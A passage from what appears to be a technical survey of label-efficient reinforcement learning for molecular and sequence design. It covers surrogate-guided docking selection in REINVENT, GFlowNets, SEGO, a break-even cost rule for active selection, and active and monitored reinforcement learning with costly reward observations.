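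The second kind of label takes thousands of times as much computing as the first. One project spent hundreds of CPU-years docking 1.4 billion molecules, or several CPU-seconds per molecule. Loeffler, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Molecular Design*, average ten 4-nanosecond simulations per molecule. One GPU simulates 150 nanoseconds a day, so each label takes about 6.4 GPU-hours. *MDForge* (2026) replaces the protein with a much simpler ring-shaped molecule, but each label still takes about 2 GPU-hours. A policy that needed 30,000 labels at 6.4 GPU-hours each would keep one GPU busy for 22 years.

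### Choosing which molecules to dock

In *Sample efficient reinforcement learning with active learning for molecular design*, Dodds, Guo and colleagues (2024) reduced the number of labels by adding active learning to REINVENT, a program that designs molecules by reinforcement learning. Its policy is a neural network that writes a molecule as a string of text, one symbol at a time. The reward is a score between 0 and 1 that combines the docking result with properties that are quick to calculate, such as the molecule's weight and how much it resembles known drugs. Only the docking is slow, so the reward model, which chemists call a surrogate, has to predict only the docking result.

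With the settings the researchers recommend, each round works as follows:

1. The policy writes 512 molecules.
2. The surrogate, a random forest of 200 decision trees, predicts a docking score for each. The spread of the trees' predictions serves as the uncertainty.
3. An upper confidence bound ranks the molecules, and the docking program labels the best 32.
4. The forest retrains on the latest 1,000 labels and chooses another 32.
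5. The policy trains on the 64 labelled molecules and ignores the other 448.

In the last step, the program calculates a target for each labelled molecule $x$,

$$\log P_{\text{target}}(x)=\log P_{\text{prior}}(x)+128\,S(x),$$

where $P_{\text{prior}}$ is the probability that the original network would write the molecule and $S$ is its total score. Training moves the policy's own log-probability towards this target. The first term keeps the policy close to realistic chemistry, because the original network learned from a database of real molecules.

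The team developed the design using a faster program that compares a molecule's shape and chemical groups with those of a known drug-like compound. A hit is a molecule that scores better than the compound known to bind. The table gives the number of hits with different core structures after 30,000 labels, averaged over three runs.

| Version | Hits |
|---|---|
| No selection | 35 |
| Label 128 of 256, train the policy on labels and predictions | 48 |
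| Label 128 of 256, train the policy on labels only | 147 |
| Label 128 of 2,048, train the policy on labels only | 537 |
| Recommended settings (64 of 512, in two steps) | 700 |

The first row is equivalent to random selection, because generating 256 molecules and training on a random 128 is equivalent to generating only 128. The first four versions all update the policy after every 128 labels, so the 15-fold increase from 35 to 537 comes from selection. The recommended settings also update the policy twice as often per label, which may account for part of their advantage.

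The surrogate's predictions were fairly accurate, with an average error of 0.046 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet training the policy on them removed most of the benefit. Early errors change which molecules the policy generates next, and the surrogate must then predict scores for molecules unlike those it learned from. The policy also found fewer hits when Dodds and colleagues added random noise to the true scores.

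The surrogate therefore helps mainly as a filter. REINVENT learns by making high-scoring molecules more probable, so it learns faster from a batch that contains more of them. Most of the improvement over 35 hits needed no uncertainty estimate, since picking the molecules with the highest predicted scores gave 116 hits, compared with 147 for the confidence bound.

When docking supplied the labels, the recommended settings raised the number of hits from 37 to 2,459 and cut the labels needed to find the first ten from 13,500 to about 3,000. However, the extra hits were often less drug-like. Dodds and colleagues suspect that some changes, such as adding groups that form hydrogen bonds, improve the docking score but make the molecule less suitable as a drug.

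They then ranked molecules by the expected total score, which they estimated from 1,000 random draws per molecule. Every hit now had a total score of at least 0.85, but the program found only about 5.5 times as many hits as it did without selection. The draws also took so much computation that the program reached its first ten docking hits only 1.1 times as fast as plain REINVENT.

### Many good candidates instead of one

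A policy that maximises a docking score tends to produce variations on one molecule. If that molecule fails in the laboratory, the variations will probably fail too. *Biological Sequence Design with GFlowNets* (Jain, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) uses a generative flow network, which learns to produce each candidate with a probability proportional to its reward. If three candidates have rewards of 5, 3 and 2, the network should produce them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, whereas a policy that maximises reward would settle on the first.

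The network builds a protein or DNA sequence $x$ one unit at a time. Training minimises

$$\left(\log\frac{Z\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t)}{R(x)}\right)^2,$$

where the product is the probability of making all the choices that lead to $x$, $R(x)$ is the reward, and $Z$ is a learned estimate of the total reward of all sequences. The expression is zero when the probability equals $R(x)/Z$.

In each round, the program fits a surrogate to all the labels so far and trains the network using an acquisition function, such as the upper confidence bound, as the reward. It then draws a batch of sequences from the network and has them labelled. Uncertainty therefore affects which sequences the network generates, not just which ones the program picks afterwards.

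The main test started from 7,830 labelled examples and ran for ten rounds of 1,000 peptides (short proteins) meant to kill microbes. The table describes the best 100 peptides. Diversity is the average distance between them, and novelty is the distance to the nearest starting example.

| Method | Average score | Diversity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow network, ensemble | 0.932 | 22.3 | 28.4 |
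| Flow network, dropout | 0.921 | 18.6 | 19.6 |
| Flow network, no uncertainty | 0.909 | 16.4 | 17.2 |
| DynaPPO (reinforcement learning) | 0.938 | 12.1 | 9.3 |

Measuring uncertainty raised the score slightly and the variety a lot. The choice between two acquisition functions made no significant difference.

The method failed at designing fluorescent proteins. Its best candidates scored 0.05, while a method that stays close to known proteins scored 0.83. All the training examples were mutations of one protein, and the surrogate predicted high scores for distant sequences that did not fluoresce. The test had only one round, so the method could not correct the surrogate with new labels. *Improved Off-policy Reinforcement Learning in Biological Sequence Design* (2024) addresses this weakness by keeping the search closer to known sequences when the surrogate is unreliable.

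### Budgets of a few hundred labels

Dodds and colleagues still needed thousands of labels. In *Sample Efficient Generative Optimization for Molecular Design*, Kopf, Nevado and Schwaller (2026) aim to use few enough labels that laboratory experiments could supply them. Their system, SEGO, combines a newer molecule generator called Saturn with a Gaussian process that takes its features from a language model.

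For each label, SEGO makes a temporary copy of the policy, trains the copy for 20 steps on the Gaussian process's predictions, and uses it to generate a set of candidates. SEGO then labels the candidate with the highest expected improvement and deletes the copy. The permanent policy trains only on real labels, so prediction errors cannot build up in it across rounds. This is consistent with Dodds and colleagues' finding that the permanent policy should not be trained on predictions.

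On five proteins, SEGO needed an average of 53 to 244 docking simulations to find ten strict hits, which also had to be drug-like and easy to make. Saturn alone needed 105 to 924, two to four times as many on each protein. The average for the hardest protein excludes one of SEGO's ten runs, which failed. *Sample Efficient Generative Molecular Optimization with Joint Self-Improvement* (2026) also reports a better result than Saturn's.

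In a simpler test with only 100 labels, SEGO found an average of 63 hits. Saturn found none, and a Gaussian process choosing from 500 random molecules found almost none, because its pool contained hardly any hits. The evidence for training the copy on predictions is weaker. Results improved steadily with more steps, but most differences between 0 and 20 steps were not statistically significant.

### How computed labels differ from human ones

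A docking program doesn't make mistakes through inattention, so there is little reason to run it 15 times on the same molecule. Results from free-energy simulations vary from run to run, but averaging several runs reduces this noise predictably. The computation needed for each label is also known in advance, and programs can run in parallel. Loeffler and colleagues used the Frontier supercomputer to label batches of up to 1,000 molecules in about 50 minutes, but on a coronavirus protein, batches of 250 yielded more suitable molecules per simulation than batches of 500.

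The main weakness of computed labels is systematic error. Loeffler's team compared both kinds with laboratory measurements for 1,014 molecules that act on the protein tankyrase. The rank correlation was 0.33 for the simulations and 0.08 for docking. If the scores and the true binding strengths followed a joint Gaussian distribution, the top 1% of molecules by docking score would bind about 0.2 standard deviations better than average, and the top 1% by simulation about 0.9 standard deviations better. The measurements came from many laboratories and contain errors, so the true correlations may be higher.

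No acquisition function in this field can detect an error in the simulation program from the program's outputs alone. If docking overrates a group of molecules, every label for that group contains the error, so the surrogate learns it and the ensemble members' predictions converge. The uncertainty falls even though the predictions are wrong about the real molecules.

Errors in the surrogate are easier to correct. Without other restrictions, REINVENT began to produce molecules with very long carbon chains because Loeffler's surrogate overrated them. If the simulation scores these molecules poorly, a few labels will correct the surrogate. By contrast, adding hydrogen-bond donors generally improves the docking score itself, so training on more docking labels would reinforce the tendency to add them. Dodds and colleagues limited the number of donors by hand.

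One protection is to label a few molecules by a more accurate method. Another is to choose varied molecules, since those that bind in different ways are less likely to share the same error. For this reason, Jain and colleagues value diversity, and Loeffler's team sorted candidates into clusters and simulated the most promising of each. The team's rule used no uncertainty estimate but found strong binders much more efficiently than random selection, at least as measured by the simulation.

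### The break-even rule

Suppose random selection needs $N$ labels to reach some result, and each costs $c$. Active selection reaches the same result with $N/g$ labels, but choosing each one costs an extra $s$. Selection is cheaper when

$$\frac{N}{g}(c+s)<Nc,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad s<(g-1)\,c.$$

The table applies the rule to a method that needs 1.3 times fewer labels. The prices are illustrative.

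| Label | Cost of a label | Most that selection may cost per label |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparison | $0.50 | $0.15 |
| Free-energy simulation | 10 GPU-hours | 3 GPU-hours |
| Automated judgement | $0.002 | $0.0006 |

The selection overhead $s$ has to include all the work that random selection would not need, such as training extra ensemble members, scoring the pool and generating candidates that nobody labels. If $g$ is 1 or less, active selection gives no net benefit, however small $s$ is.

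The factor $g$ compares the number of labels needed to reach the same result. The 66-fold increase in docking hits compares results from the same number of labels, so it is not a value of $g$. For the first ten hits, $g$ is about 4.5, so selection could take as long as 3.5 docking runs per label without making the search slower overall. That is about 18 seconds if a run takes five seconds. SEGO's 20 training steps per label could easily take longer than that, but they would add little to a simulation that takes 6.4 GPU-hours.

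Setting up and tuning the method adds a fixed cost $F$, which must satisfy

$$F<\frac{N}{g}\bigl[(g-1)c-s\bigr].$$

With 1,000 human labels at $0.50 each, a $g$ of 1.3 and a selection cost of $0.05 per label, selection saves money only if $F$ is below about $77. One or two hours of an engineer's time could cost that much. A small saving on cheap labels is therefore worth pursuing only in a large project or with a method that works without tuning.

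A method that needs fewer labels can still take longer to finish. On one of the five proteins, SEGO needed 133 labels and Saturn needed 518. If the same numbers held for Loeffler's simulations, SEGO would use about 850 GPU-hours for its labels and Saturn 3,300. But SEGO chooses one molecule at a time. With the ten simulations for a molecule running in parallel, each label takes about 38 minutes, so SEGO would need three and a half days. Saturn's recommended batch is 16 molecules, so with 160 GPUs it could finish its simulations in under a day. For a team with idle GPUs and a deadline, the method that needs more labels may be the better choice. Kopf and colleagues list batch selection as future work.

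A method that needs fewer labels can also use better ones, because it can spend more compute on each. According to Kopf and colleagues, methods that need many labels have to rely on programs that take little compute, which are easier to exploit. Docking correlates poorly with experiment, so a few hundred simulations may be more useful than tens of thousands of docking runs.

### Paying to see a reward

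The break-even rule compares average costs over a whole project. A learner could also decide at every step whether the next label is worth its cost. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem. The learner receives a reward for every action but must pay a query cost $c$ to see it. In a clinical trial, for example, a treatment helps or harms the patient whether or not anyone pays for the test that measures the outcome.

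In the simplest version, the learner repeatedly chooses among several actions with unknown average rewards. Over $n$ rounds, it tries to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}(\mu^*-R_t+c\,Q_t)\right],$$

where $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best action, $R_t$ is the reward received, and $Q_t$ is 1 if the learner paid to see it and 0 otherwise.

The best strategy is to query every round for a while and then stop permanently. After a round without a query, the learner has the same information and one fewer round in which to use it, so a label that was not worth requesting before is still not worth requesting.

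The problem is harder when each reward observation carries a fixed penalty $c$. If two actions differ by $\Delta$ in average reward, telling them apart takes about $1/\Delta^2$ observations. Without the penalty, each observation of the worse action loses only $\Delta$, for a total loss of about $1/\Delta$. With the penalty, the total is about $c/\Delta^2$, which is much larger when $\Delta$ is small. In the worst case, the loss over $n$ rounds then grows as $n^{2/3}$ instead of $n^{1/2}$. Over a million rounds, that is about 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

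Deciding when to stop querying is also hard. One more observation rarely changes which action looks best, so a learner that considers only the value of the next label will stop too early. Krueger and colleagues instead estimate how many queries in a row it would take to change which action looks best. The learner continues if the total cost of those queries is less than a multiple of the expected loss from committing now. For example, with a multiple of 1, if it would take 30 queries at a cost of 2 each, the learner continues while the expected loss is 100 and stops once it falls below 60. In tests, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it was more reliable across different query costs. Daniel and colleagues also used a threshold, $\lambda$, to decide when to stop querying with a Gaussian process, but it does not depend on the cost of a label or on how much time is left to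 use the answer.

In tasks with several states, some rewards are never worth buying because every policy collects them, like the reward of state a in the earlier three-state example. Krueger and colleagues set the number of queries for each state and action to

$$\frac{k\times\text{episodes left}\times\text{value of knowing the reward}}{c},$$

where $k$ controls how readily the learner asks. With $k=1$, 1,000 episodes left, a value of 0.05 per episode and a price of 10, the learner would buy five labels.

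This rule did well in a corridor that forked only at the end, where it skipped the states that every route shares. In a plain chain of states, it requested too many labels and did worse than simpler rules, and never asking did remarkably well when the penalty for each label was high. The researchers call their experiments limited. A follow-up paper, *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018), describes the opposite case, a fork near the start, where every reward matters to the first choice and the learner should query everywhere.

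Monitored Markov decision processes extend the idea to situations where seeing a reward depends on more than accepting a fixed penalty. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes a separate process, the monitor, which determines whether the learner sees its reward. The monitor can have its own state, such as the battery level of a measuring device or the location of a human expert. In one example, the learner can switch monitoring on with a button but receives a penalty while it is on. Once the learner knows where the reward is, the best policy is to go there with monitoring off. A hidden reward gives the learner no information, unlike a reward of zero, which shows that an action earned nothing.

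Some rewards may stay hidden no matter what the learner does. In an example from *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), one path leads to gold and another to either a snake or a more valuable treasure, but the learner can never observe which. Taking the second path repeatedly would teach the learner nothing, so the paper recommends assuming the worst and choosing the gold. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) considers reward models that predict unseen rewards from observed ones. Such a model could make the second path worth taking, but only if the rewards observed elsewhere are a reliable guide to the reward there.
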